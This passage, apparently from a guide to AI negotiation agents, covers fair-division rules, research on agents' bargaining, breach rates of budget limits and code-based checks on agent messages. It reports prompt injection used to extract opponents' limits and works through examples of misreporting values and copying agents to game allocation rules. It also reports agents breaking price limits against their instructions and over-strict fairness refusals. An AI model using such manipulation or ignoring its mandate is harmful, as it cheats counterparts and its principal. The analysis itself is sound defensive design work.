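The agent also has to keep some information private. In Project Deal, one participant's agent advertised for a bike and said it had "up to $100" to spend. The agent for the folding bike's owner asked for $75, and they settled on $65. One case isn't enough to tell whether the announcement raised the price, particularly since every participant had the same budget. In the running case, a similar disclosure by the buyer's agent could raise the price from about 80 to 119.

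Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence of how much such a leak helps the other side. In one version of their test, the agent learned the opponent's true reservation value, urgency and stance before bargaining began. This information raised Claude Opus 4.7's results from their usual level to that of the calculated best strategy, which doesn't have access to it. GPT-4o mini gained very little from the same information. A leak therefore does the most harm when the other side has a strong agent, which is also when unequal skill puts the principal at most risk.

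Hints helped the models far less than facts did. Given only the correct probabilities for the opponent's hidden traits, Claude Opus 4.7 closed just 1% of the gap, and GPT-4o mini did slightly worse than it did without them. Telling these models that the budget is "tight but flexible" may therefore do limited damage, while stating a maximum does a great deal.

An agent can also give its limit away through its offers. Deng and colleagues found in early trials that their agents sometimes treated their worst acceptable price as a target, as if a contractor's agent told not to go below 40 were to offer 40. They had to repeat in the instructions that the limit was absolute and that the aim was the best possible price, which eliminated the behaviour except in very rare cases. They used a 2023 model and expected such reminders to become unnecessary, but a principal can check in a few rehearsals whether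 an agent still needs them. It helps to state a target alongside the limit, such as a price of 60 for the buyer's agent.

Opponents may also try to extract an agent's limit. A language model holds its private instructions and the opponent's messages in the same stream of text, so a cleverly worded message may get it to repeat what it should keep secret. In the competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues, some entrants used prompt injection, and others told their agents to conceal their strategy. The researchers count both among the tactics that affected results but that theories of human bargaining don't cover.

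The surest defence is to leave the true limit out of the instructions. The buyer could tell its agent to pay at most 90, without revealing that its true limit is 120. If the agent leaks its limit, contractor 1 can push the price no higher than 90, which still leaves the buyer a gain of 30. But the agent will turn down a contractor that holds out for 95, unless it can ask the buyer for a higher limit.

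## Splitting a divisible resource

Auctions and price bargaining settle who does a job and at what price. When several parties have a claim to the same resource, they instead need to settle how much of it each should get. The resource might be computing time, network bandwidth, a budget or hours on a shared machine, all of which can be divided into shares of almost any size. Splitting suits parties that have equal rights to the resource and don't want to pay one another, such as two firms that bought a computer cluster together. If one party owns the resource and wants money for it, an auction usually works better.

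Suppose the cluster has 100 free hours in the daytime (resource A) and 100 at night (resource B), and each firm sends an agent to divide them. Agent 1's firm values a daytime hour at 2 and a night hour at 1, while agent 2's firm values them at 1 and 2. If the agents split both resources evenly, each gets hours worth 150 to its firm, for a total of 300. If each takes all of the resource its firm prefers, each gets 200, for a total of 400. The numbers come from *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* by Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), who suspected that language-model agents would settle for the even split.

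### Fair and efficient divisions

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) defines the two main standards of fairness. A division among *n* participants is proportional if each gets at least 1/*n* of the total value, as it judges that value. Each firm values all the hours at 300, so a proportional division gives each at least 150. A division is envy-free if no participant would rather have another's share.

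With two participants and nothing left over, these standards are equivalent, because an agent that values its own share at 150 or more values the other share at 150 or less. With three, envy-freeness is stricter. Suppose agent 3 joins, with the same values as agent 2. Agent 1 gets 50 A, agent 2 gets 50 A and 50 B, and agent 3 gets 50 B. Each agent values its own share at 100 or more, which is at least a third of 300, so the division is proportional. But agent 1 values agent 2's share at 150 and its own at 100, so it envies agent 2.

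An efficient division gives the largest total value, which is 400 for the two firms. Economists also use a weaker standard, Pareto efficiency, which requires only that nobody can gain without somebody else losing.

| Division | Agent 1's value | Agent 2's value | Total | Envy-free | Pareto efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 gets everything | 300 | 0 | 300 | No | Yes |
| Each gets half of A and half of B | 150 | 150 | 300 | Yes | No |
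| Agent 1 gets 75 A; agent 2 gets 25 A and 100 B | 150 | 225 | 375 | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 1 gets all of A; agent 2 gets all of B | 200 | 200 | 400 | Yes | Yes |

In the third row, agent 1 would gain 50 from agent 2's 25 daytime hours, while agent 2 would lose 25 by giving them up. If agent 1 paid 40 for them, both would be better off. Without money, agent 1 has only daytime hours to offer in return, so no trade can help both.

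Adding up values also requires a common unit. If agent 1 claimed values of 20 and 10 instead of 2 and 1, a rule that maximised the reported total would give it everything.

### Cut-and-choose

In cut-and-choose, one agent divides everything into two bundles and the other picks one. If agent 1 cuts without knowing agent 2's values, its safest choice is two bundles it values equally, because it then gets 150 whichever one agent 2 leaves. One such cut puts 75 A in the first bundle and 25 A plus 100 B in the second. Agent 2 values them at 75 and 225 and takes the second, so the agents end up with 150 and 225.

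Agent 1 could also have made two equal bundles by halving both resources, which would have given each agent 150. The total therefore depends on which equal cut the cutter makes.

A cutter that knows the other side's values can do much better. Agent 1 can offer 100 A plus 25 B against 75 B. Agent 2 values both bundles at 150, so agent 1 only has to move a little B into the second bundle to make agent 2 choose it. Agent 1 keeps nearly 225. An agent should therefore try to cut if it knows the other's values, and to choose if it doesn't. If agent 2 reveals in its opening message how much it needs the nights, it gives agent 1 this advantage.

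Choosing takes almost no skill. The chooser compares two bundles and takes the one it values more, so it always gets at least half by its own valuation. A principal that doubts its agent's bargaining ability can safely give it this role. For three or more parties, envy-free procedures exist but need many more cuts.

### The Nash bargaining solution

John Nash proposed a rule in 1950 that uses both sides' values. It picks the division that maximises

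(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂),

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the values the agents get, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are their outside options. Nash showed that this is the only rule that meets four requirements: the result is Pareto efficient, parties in identical positions get equal amounts, the units of measurement don't matter, and removing an option that nobody would have chosen changes nothing.

If neither firm gets any hours when the talks fail, both outside options are zero. The product is then 22,500 for the even split, 33,750 for cut-and-choose and 40,000 when each agent takes its preferred resource. Moving one night hour from agent 2 to agent 1 in that last division would lower the product to 201 × 198, or 39,798. If agent 1 multiplied its stated values by ten, every product would be ten times as large and the best division would stay the same.

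Outside options can greatly change the division. Suppose agent 1 could get hours worth 190 from another supplier. The product is then largest when agent 1 gets 100 A and 45 B, worth 245, and agent 2 gets 55 B, worth 110. Agent 2 now has less than half by its own valuation, so the division is no longer proportional. Firms that want equal treatment can agree to count both outside options as zero. The rule then always gives an envy-free division, even among many agents, provided the resources are divisible and each agent's values add up.

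### Adjusted winner and how to cheat it

Somebody has to know both sides' values to apply Nash's rule. Adjusted winner, designed by Steven Brams and Alan Taylor, collects them as points. *The Adjusted Winner Procedure* (2015) notes that New York University patented it, and that the agreement between Israel and Egypt during Jimmy Carter's presidency came very close to what it would have predicted. *Information Theoretic cutting of a cake* (2012) sets out the steps, which work as follows with 100 points per agent:

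1. Each agent spreads its points over the resources according to their value to it, and sends the list to a neutral third party.
2. Each resource goes to the agent that gave it more points.
3. If one agent now has more points than the other, it hands over resources or parts of them until both have the same number, each by its own count. It starts with the resource on which the two agents' points have the closest ratio, because that transfer costs it least for each point the other gains.

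The result is envy-free, Pareto efficient and equitable (both agents get the same number of points). In the cluster, agent 1 honestly gives 66.7 points to A and 33.3 to B, and agent 2 does the reverse. Each wins its preferred resource, for 66.7 points, so the third party transfers nothing.

Now suppose agent 1 knows agent 2's values and reports 34 points for A and 66 for B. It still outbids agent 2 on A, 34 to 33.3, and narrowly loses B, 66 to 66.7. But it appears to have won only 34 points, so the third party transfers a fraction *x* of B to it, where

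34 + 66*x* = 66.7 × (1 − *x*), which gives *x* = 0.246.

Agent 1 gets all of A and about 24.6 units of B, together worth about 225 to it. Agent 2's value falls from 200 to about 151.

The lie is risky, though. If agent 1 had reported 33 points for A and 67 for B, it would have lost A, won B and then returned about a quarter of B, leaving it with night hours worth 75. An error of one point therefore lowers its result by 150. If both agents lie, with agent 2 reporting 66 for A and 34 for B, each wins the resource it values less and gets only 100. The third party should collect both lists before either agent has seen the other's, and an agent shouldn't discuss its values beforehand.

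Nash's rule has the same weakness. With the same false report, agent 1 would get about 24.2 units of B in addition to A.

A strategy-proof version exists, but it wastes part of the resource. Richard Cole, Vasilis Gkatzelis and Gagan Goel designed a rule that calculates Nash's division and then gives each agent only a fraction of its share. The more an agent's presence reduces what the others get, the smaller its fraction. In the cluster, agent 2 would get 300 if it were alone but gets 200 with agent 1 present, so agent 1 keeps 200/300, or two-thirds, of its share. The same holds for agent 2, so each ends with 133 and a third of the hours go unused. Halving both resources gives each agent 150 and is also strategy-proof, because the agents don't report any values. An even split can therefore be a sensible choice between agents that don't trust each other.

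### Sharing processors and memory

When agents know how much of a single resource they need, the usual standard is max-min fairness, which raises all shares together and stops raising an agent's share once that agent has what it asked for. If three agents ask for 20, 50 and 60 units of bandwidth and 100 units are available, they get 20, 40 and 40.

Computing tasks usually need several resources at once. In 2011, Ali Ghodsi and colleagues proposed dominant resource fairness to divide them. An agent's dominant resource is the one it needs most of, measured as a share of the total supply. The rule gives every agent an equal share of its dominant resource and makes that share as large as the supply allows.

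Their standard example has 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of agent M's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, which is 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so its dominant resource is memory. Each of agent P's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 GB, so its dominant resource is processors, at 1/3 per task. If M runs *m* tasks and P runs *p*, equal dominant shares require

2*m*/9 = *p*/3, so *p* = 2*m*/3.

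Together they use *m* + 3*p* = 3*m* processors, which reaches the limit of 9 when *m* = 3 and *p* = 2. M gets 3 processors and 12 GB, P gets 6 processors and 2 GB, and each has two-thirds of its dominant resource. Neither can use the remaining 4 GB without more processors. If they had split both resources equally, M could have run 2.25 tasks and P 1.5, so each runs a third more tasks with this allocation.

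Agent M can't gain by misstating its needs.

| What M claims to need per task | Tasks M can really run |
|---|---|
| 1 processor and 4 GB (true) | 3 |
| 2 processors and 4 GB | 2.25 |
| 1 processor and 6 GB | 2.25 |
| 1 processor and 3 GB | 2.7 |

The general argument has two cases. If a lie lowers everyone's dominant share or leaves it unchanged, the liar gets no more of its true dominant resource, so it can't run more tasks. If the lie raises the dominant share, all the other agents get more of everything they use, including the resource that had run out. That leaves less of that resource for the liar, so it can't run more tasks in this case either.

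This argument assumes that every agent needs some of each resource, in fixed proportions, and has no use for anything extra. The firms in the cluster example don't meet this assumption, because a daytime hour can replace a night hour. An agent that could resell spare memory wouldn't meet it either.

The rule also assumes that each party appears only once, but software agents are easy to copy. If M registers as two agents with the same needs, its copies together run about 4.2 tasks instead of 3, and P falls from 2 to about 1.4. The platform should give each principal one share, however many agents that principal runs.

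### Whether language models fall back on even splits

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) directly tests Albayaydh and Zhao's suspicion. Two agents bought resources such as wood and stone from a common pool to complete private projects. One project might turn 3 wood and 2 stone into 50 points. In each round, the agents exchanged up to five messages each and then submitted their purchases simultaneously. If their combined request for any resource exceeded the pool's supply, both got nothing. The researchers ran 720 games of four rounds with GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 Flash, using only problems that each model could solve alone when it had all the information.

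The agents asked for identical amounts of a resource, an even split, in 12.5% of rounds. About half of those rounds still reached the best joint result, so only 6.1% of all rounds had both an even split and a worse result. Averaged over all the pairings, the agents missed the best result in about 48% of rounds, so even splits occurred in roughly one in eight of these failures. Even splits were most common with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (15.9% of rounds) and least common with GPT-5 mini (10.7%).

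Not knowing the other side's needs seems to explain much of the agents' habit of splitting evenly. When Yao and colleagues showed GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash each other's projects before they talked, the share of rounds with a wasteful even split fell from 5.0% to 1.7%, and the pair's joint reward rose from 79.6% to 85.3% of the maximum. But the agents reached the maximum no more often, because they now tended to fix on an early plan and repeat it. They repeated the last division in 46.7% of the rounds they could have improved on, up from 23.1%.

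Other mistakes reduced the agents' rewards more than even splits did. In 15.7% of rounds, the agents asked for too much and lost everything. A language model that reviewed the transcripts judged that an agent had abandoned an agreement in 41.7% of those rounds. Sometimes the agent that had proposed a division worked out a new one from scratch instead of using its own proposal. Still, when the agents' goals conflicted most, exchanging messages raised the earnings of pairs of the same model from 18.0% to 63.2% of the best joint reward. To keep those gains, the parties can have ordinary code carry out the agreed division instead of relying on the agents to follow it.

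*From Chats to Markets* (2026) also found that agents often miss the best deal, but not because they insist on equality. In its 160 commercial negotiation tasks, Claude reached a deal with close to the largest possible total 21.2% of the time, and GPT-5.4 14.5% of the time. Claude's deals were often lopsided. Each model achieved both a high total and a fairly even division in only about 8% of cases.

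### Trading away from an even split

Another way to test the claim is to start agents at an even split and see how far they move from it. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this with coloured chips in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*. Each of three players began with 10 chips of every colour. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, while each player had a private value of $0.10 to $1.00 for chips of each other colour. Players took turns proposing trades, three each, which the others could accept or refuse.

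The researchers had 216 people play for money, then gave the same starting positions to groups of GPT-4o agents, Gemini 1.5 Pro agents and Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent is an ordinary program written for this game. It starts with every possible set of values for its opponents, rules out those that don't fit the trades those opponents accept or refuse, and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain. The table gives the average gain from trade as a percentage of the largest possible gain.

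| Players | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 59 | 54 |
| GPT-4o | 69 | 62 | 54 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42 | 42 | 37 |
| Bayesian agents | 74 | 80 | 73 |

GPT-4o moved well away from the even split and did about as well as people. If two agents in the cluster started with half of each resource and captured 62% of the possible gain, they would raise the total from 300 to 362.

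People favoured even exchanges, typically offering one chip for each chip they wanted. In the three-colour game, GPT-4o's typical accepted offer gave 1.6 chips for each chip it received. Its accepted offers earned it $0.44 on average, compared with $1.21 for people and $3.17 for Bayesian agents. GPT-4o's groups still did well because the extra chips it gave away went to other copies of GPT-4o. Qian and colleagues never mixed the types of player, but they warn that a tougher opponent could exploit an agent that trades this way. Asking the models to generate several proposals and choose among them hardly improved the results.

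Two smaller models did behave roughly as Albayaydh and Zhao suspected. About 90% of the offers from Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini were to trade one chip for one other chip, and both models gained much less than GPT-4o. They also had trouble proposing valid trades, so their caution may partly reflect difficulty with the game. All the models in this study date from 2024 or 2025.

Training may also help models find better trades. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) trained a model to negotiate over several turns, including in a game where two agents divide 3 books, 1 hat and 2 balls. In one example, the trained agent values each book at 2 and the hat at 0, while its partner values the hat at 6 and the books at 0. If the trained agent takes the books and its partner takes the hat, each earns 6 points, and they can then take a ball each. Negotiators call this kind of trade logrolling. Trading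 an early start for vacation in the job negotiations works the same way.

### What language models accept as fair

Language models also recognise good trades when they can see what the other side values. Han and colleagues told models that they were one of four pirates dividing ten items of treasure, and compared their answers with those of 150 people. In one condition, the models could see how the other pirates valued the relevant bundles and could ask to swap. When a swap would leave both sides at least as well off, every model made one in over 80% of cases, compared with fewer than 50% for people. Most models never made a swap that helped another pirate at their own expense, though a substantial share of people did. This test is easier than a real negotiation, because the models didn't have to discover the other side's values.

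The models also rated fewer shares acceptable than people did. In one comparison, every division was either proportional or met one of two looser standards. People called their share acceptable 80% of the time when they saw only their own items, and 86% of the time when they saw everyone's. For GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent model tested, the figures were 33% and 19%. Such an agent could refuse a share that its principal would accept, and get nothing if the talks then fail. The principal can reduce this risk by stating the smallest acceptable share as a number, such as 150 in the cluster.

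Strict fairness standards do more harm with indivisible items, because an exactly fair division often doesn't exist. Two agents can't share one hat equally unless they take turns or one compensates the other. Han and colleagues studied only indivisible items, so their models might apply less strict standards to a divisible resource such as processor hours.

Whether a language model favors equality can depend on how the question is asked. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four models from 2024 to divide items fairly among other people. When the models constructed a division themselves, they rarely chose the one that made everyone's gains most equal, although people often preferred it. But when they picked from a list, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently chose the most equal option.

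Choosing the most equal division can leave everyone worse off. In one of Hosseini and Khanna's examples, two people could get 35 each if one of three items goes unused, or 45 and 65 if they use all three. A principal that gives its agent a list of possible divisions should therefore say whether it wants the most equal one or the most valuable one.

### A shared stock that can run out

A resource should be split evenly when the participants are alike, and the harder problem may be limiting their total use. GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests this with agents that fish in the same lake. Under the rules given in *Theory of Scene* (2026), the lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and each agent privately chooses its catch every month. The remaining stock then doubles, up to 100 tons. The lake collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons, and the game ends after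 12 months.

Five agents can each take 10 tons from the lake every month, because the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100. Over a year, each gets 120 tons. If each takes 12 tons a month instead, the stock falls to 80 tons in the second month and 40 in the third, when the agents empty the lake. Each ends up with an average of 32 tons.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) notes that most groups of language-model agents in the original study failed to preserve the resource. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), the main cause was poor reasoning about the long-term effects of each catch, and later work found that agents did better when they explicitly considered future consequences. The original results come from models of 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of how often current models would fail.

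Simpler learning programs can solve the problem, though not always fairly. *Kant-Q* (2026) trained one set of programs to maximise the group's total catch. They kept the fish stock from collapsing for all 12 months and caught 113 tons each on average, but some took much more than others. Programs that learned one catch size for everyone caught 120 tons each. The operator of a shared pool can get the same result by capping the monthly total at 50 tons and giving each agent a quota of 10.

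Equal quotas stop working when the resource can't support everyone. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five language-model agents wrote and voted on their own fishing rules, which the simulation enforced as short programs. In the harshest version, fishing alone couldn't sustain all five agents. They readily drafted rules that would remove a member to save the rest, but almost never passed them. Principals who share a pool should therefore agree on who gives way in a shortage before their agents start using it.

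## Limiting and checking an agent from outside the model

Code can enforce a quota on a group of simulated fishers, or a price limit on a buyer's agent, whatever the agents decide. The alternative is to write the limit into the prompt and rely on the model to follow it. Several research groups have measured how often models fail to do so.

### How often agents break their own limits

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over 50 real products, including cars, houses and electronic devices. The buyer's agent knew its budget, the seller's agent knew its wholesale cost, and both had instructions to reject any deal that broke these limits. Budgets ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost, and at that lowest budget no deal should happen.

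| Model | Bought over budget (%) | Sold below cost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.36 | 1.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18 | 0.71 |
| o3 | 2.73 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 2.98 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78 | 2.14 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25 | 5.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76 | 7.91 |

GPT-3.5's over-budget rate is above 10% in the paper's text but 6.25% in its table. Buyers overspent only when their budgets were below the retail price. When buyers had the lowest budgets, sellers running Qwen2.5-7B sold below cost almost 18.5% of the time. GPT-4o read each conversation to decide whether the parties had agreed and at what price, so some of the recorded overspending and below-cost sales may be misreadings.

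Newer models generally do better, with some exceptions. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a seller's agent that had a private cost and bargained with several buyers at once. The table shows how often the agent broke the rule against selling below that cost.

| Seller's model | Three buyers (%) | Five more varied buyers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 0.0 | 0.0 |
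| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2.6, reasoning | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2.6, no reasoning | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, reasoning | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, no reasoning | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 5.9 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.9 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.9 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, no reasoning | 38.3 | 45.3 |

Limits are harder to respect when the agent has to calculate them. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a supplier and a retailer agreed on a quantity and a total payment, and the retailer had to work out its expected revenue from uncertain demand. At least one side accepted an expected loss 36.2% of the time with GPT-4o mini, 20.0% with Qwen2.5-14B and 2.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rate averaged 0.6% across three mid-range models and was zero for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. In 109 of the 138 loss-making deals, the retailer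 agreed to pay more than its expected revenue.

GPT-4o mini did much better when it only had to compare a price with a stated limit. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it committed no serious violations in 1,800 negotiations, while Qwen3.6 Plus, Grok 4.20 and GLM-5.1, which are far stronger bargainers, committed them in 2.06%, 1.50% and 1.33% of theirs, respectively. A low breach rate on one task is therefore weak evidence that a model will have a low rate on another.

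*When LLM Agents Negotiate* concludes that instructions alone are enough for the strongest models, which seems too generous. The flagship models had no losses in 720 negotiations with copies of themselves, but their true loss rate could still be about 0.4%, or 40 bad contracts in 10,000. When they negotiated with one another, 3 of the 480 deals in which Qwen3-Max was the seller left one side with an expected loss. Comparing a price with a limit takes one line of code, so even a rare breach isn't worth risking.

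Training can also reduce breaches. Liu and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-30B with a penalty for selling below cost, and its error rate fell from about 25% to 0.5% within 12 training steps. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports a similar result for buyers that overspent. But few principals will train their own negotiator, and those that do still need the check in code, because training only makes a breach less likely.

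### Write the mandate

The mandate should state what the agent may agree to in terms that a program can check, so "Get a good price" is too vague. For the running case, the buyer could write the following.

| Term | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Purchase | One cleaning of this data set, with an error rate below 1% in 500 randomly chosen records |
| Sellers | The three invited contractors |
| Price it may accept alone | At most 90 in total, including fees |
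| Price that needs approval | Above 90 and up to 120 |
| Payment | Only after the work passes the test |
| Length | At most 10 turns with each contractor |
| End of authority | Noon on Friday, or the first acceptance |

Without a mandate, an agent can stay within its budget and pay a reasonable price for something its principal doesn't want, like the agent that bought its owner a second copy of his snowboard. The check in the last row prevents the costlier mistake of accepting two proposals for the same job. If an agent accepts proposals of 60 and 80 from two contractors, each is under its limit of 90, but its principal owes 140 for a job worth 120.

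The turn limit stops agents that would otherwise keep negotiating too long. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments with negotiations over consumer products, some buyers kept asking for a lower price after the seller had given its final price, until they reached the 30-round limit. Weaker models with low budgets did this most. Without the limit, the principal would first notice the problem through a rising bill for model use and a shortage of deals.

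### Keep the true limit out of the model's reach

The model's prompt should give only the working limit of 90, because the model can't reveal the true ceiling of 120 if it never receives it. The code that checks the agent's messages holds that ceiling.

Instructions to keep a limit secret often fail. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that three small GPT models, acting as sellers, often revealed their lowest acceptable price early, against instructions. Negotiations with two of the models tested tended to settle at the seller's floor of $225,000, while people settled at about $230,000. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) reports that "Inject+Voss", a successful entry in Vaccaro and colleagues' negotiation competition, used prompt injection to make opposing agents reveal their private positions.

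An agent can also reveal its limit without stating it. Before training, the Qwen3-30B buyer in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* tended to open with an offer extremely close to its budget. In the running case, a buyer's agent that opens at 118 has already given away nearly all of the surplus.

An agent also seems to bargain less well when it knows it has money to spare. In the consumer experiments, many buyers disclosed their budget when the seller asked, and some then paid more than the retail price because the seller had raised its offer towards that figure. Average discounts were almost 9 percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. Part of that gap is automatic, since a buyer with little money can't accept a small discount, but buyers with ample budgets also tended to accept any price they could afford.

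If an agent leaks its price ceiling, the record shows the seller's asking price jumping to just below that ceiling after one of the agent's messages. The checking code must not cause such a leak. If it rejects an offer of 125 with the error "above the ceiling of 120", the ceiling is now in the model's input and can appear in its messages to the seller. The error message should include only the fact that the agent lacks authority. A model could still find the ceiling by trying different prices, so the code should pause the negotiation after two such errors.

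### Fix the message format

When agents negotiate in ordinary sentences, a program has to work out whether they have agreed and on what. Albayaydh and Zhao audited their own experiment and showed how easily this goes wrong. In the experiment, pairs of agents divided two resources, as in the computer cluster example.

In free conversation, the program first counted agreements in 70% of trials with Llama 3.1 8B. After a correction to how it detected acceptances, it counted 27 agreements in a new run of 30 trials. Reading the three remaining failures showed that in one, the agents had clearly agreed on a division but never used the word "ACCEPT", which the program required. In another, the word was there but not on a line of its own. In the third, an agent had added "ACCEPT" to its own counter-proposal, which was real confusion. The agents had therefore agreed in about 29 of the 30 trials.

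A similar bug affected their auction. The program took the first number in each reply as the bid, even though it could be a step number if the model had numbered its reasoning. This made Llama 4 Scout, the other model they tested, look less honest than it was until they fixed the program and reran the auction.

In a real negotiation, errors like these could cancel a deal that both sides believe they have made, or record it at the wrong price. Each message should therefore have separate fields for its type, job number, turn number, total price, currency and expiry time. An acceptance should name the offer it accepts, so that no agent can accept its own offer.

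Each field also needs a clear definition, because an agent can enter the wrong quantity. In four contracts in the supply-chain experiments, GPT-4o mini entered the price per unit where the total payment belonged. If a contractor charging 0.06 per record for 1,000 records does this, it means 60, but a program would read its offer as 0.06 for the whole job. This mistake usually produces a price far outside the expected range, so code can detect it and return the message for correction.

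### Check each message in code

Albayaydh and Zhao's main proposal is a verification layer between the agents that checks each A2A message against the protocol's rules. If a message breaks a firm rule, for example by making an offer after the deadline, the layer returns it to the sender with an explanation. If a message is valid but looks like a mistake, the layer flags it and forwards it. The layer also logs everything.

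They tested the layer on the two-resource task, with agents negotiating in free conversation, with a fixed message format, or with both the format and the verification layer. Efficiency is the total value the agents obtained as a share of the largest possible total. An even split scores 0.75 in the cluster example, though the trials varied the agents' values.

| Model | Condition | Agreements in 30 trials | Average efficiency when they agreed | Standard deviation |
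|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 27 (about 29 after the audit) | 0.753 | 0.102 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed format | 30 | 0.758 | 0.152 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Format and verification | 30 | 0.782 | 0.083 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 28 | 0.761 | 0.093 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed format | 30 | 0.835 | 0.066 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Format and verification | 30 | 0.828 | 0.058 |

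The fixed format raised agreement to 100% for both models, but little room for improvement remained after the audit. It most clearly helped Llama 4 Scout, whose average efficiency rose by 0.074. Verification then changed the averages by 0.024 and −0.007, both well within what chance could produce in 30 trials.

Albayaydh and Zhao regard the smaller spread of outcomes as their most robust result. Verification cut the standard deviation almost in half for Llama 3.1 8B, which is unlikely to be chance, but the change for Llama 4 Scout was so small that chance could easily explain it. They had planned to count how often the layer intervened but don't report a count, so it's unclear which checks made the difference. They also didn't measure how much delay the layer adds.

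One of their rules forbids an agent to worsen its own terms two turns in a row without giving a reason. This rule needs changing before anyone copies it, because it prohibits normal bargaining. A buyer that raises its offer from 60 to 65 and then to 70 without giving a reason would break it.

In their second-price auction, the verification layer was active throughout, but it couldn't detect untruthful bids because it had no access to what the item was worth to each bidder. Three agents bid for an item that was worth, for example, 40, 65 and 90 to them. With both models, the item went to the bidder who valued it most in all 30 trials, but the winning bid was truthful in all 30 with Llama 4 Scout and in only 1 with Llama 3.1 8B. The smaller model's winning bids ranged from 75 to 100, and because the next bidder was at 65, these errors didn't change the winner or the price. With closer competition,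 a bid of 75 would have lost the item to a rival bidding 80, and a bid of 100 would have beaten a rival bidding 95 at a loss of 5.

In a third task, three agents had six rounds to agree on who would do each of five jobs. They succeeded in 1 of 24 trials, with an efficiency of 52.2%. By mistake, the program gave the agents the same strict format in every condition, and the researchers used up their quota of model calls before they could run the rest. They kept no transcripts of this task. The result suggests that three small models struggle to agree on an exact assignment, but it does not show whether verification helps.

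The study is a preprint with at most 30 trials per condition. It tested two Llama models, small by current standards, from a single hosting company, and each model negotiated only with copies of itself. It is moderately good evidence for using fixed message formats. The breach rates of other models are stronger evidence for checking messages in code than these averages are.

A shared verification layer also can't enforce the buyer's ceiling, because the contractors might learn the ceiling from it. The buyer therefore needs a second check on its own side, which every outgoing message must pass:

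1. The message is in the right format and comes before the deadline.
2. It goes to an invited contractor and concerns the authorised job.
3. The total price, including fees, is at most 90, or a person has approved a higher one.
4. The agent has not already accepted another proposal, and has no other offer open that a contractor could accept.

The code has to check offers as well as acceptances, because an offer of 125 becomes a deal as soon as the contractor accepts it. If the price limit depends on a calculated figure, such as expected revenue, the code should calculate that figure too.

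Albayaydh and Zhao acknowledge that their layer can't detect manipulation in the text of a valid message. The surest remedy is to remove free text when the agents are negotiating only price and quantity. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* repeated its 2,160 main negotiations using only structured offers, and the main patterns persisted. Agents that must find a trade across several terms still need some way to ask questions.

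### Let code set the price

Some designers don't let the model set the price at all. Cognizant, an IT services company, has built a demonstration in which language models search for and compare suppliers, while ordinary code sets every binding price. Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (September 2026) calls this code an arbiter. The code is deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same result.

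The buyer's side gives the arbiter a description of what it wants and its private ceiling. Code on the seller's side submits the seller's floor as a sealed bid. If the floor is above the ceiling, there is no deal. Otherwise the price is halfway between them, which is the Nash bargaining solution for this case. A ceiling of 1,000 and a floor of 910 give a price of 955. If the catalogue price is below the buyer's ceiling, the arbiter uses the catalogue price instead. The customer must approve the offer separately before any money moves.

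This prevents a model from inventing a price, or from conceding because the other side was friendly. But the companies behind the models still have a reason to lie. A seller with a true floor of 910 that reports 990 gets 995, so its gain rises from 45 to 85 and the buyer's falls from 45 to 5. The seller's only risk is losing the deal if the buyer's ceiling is below 990. Cognizant acknowledges that its rule doesn't guarantee truthful reports. In the example used for Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, misreporting under the same halfway rule cost the parties 16% of the available surplus on average.

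Each side can also work out the other's limit from the price. A seller that truthfully reported its floor of 910 and received a price of 955 can double the price and subtract its floor to get the buyer's ceiling of 1,000. It then knows exactly how far to exaggerate next time. The buyer can calculate the seller's floor in the same way, and because it may decline the offer, it can do so without having to trade.

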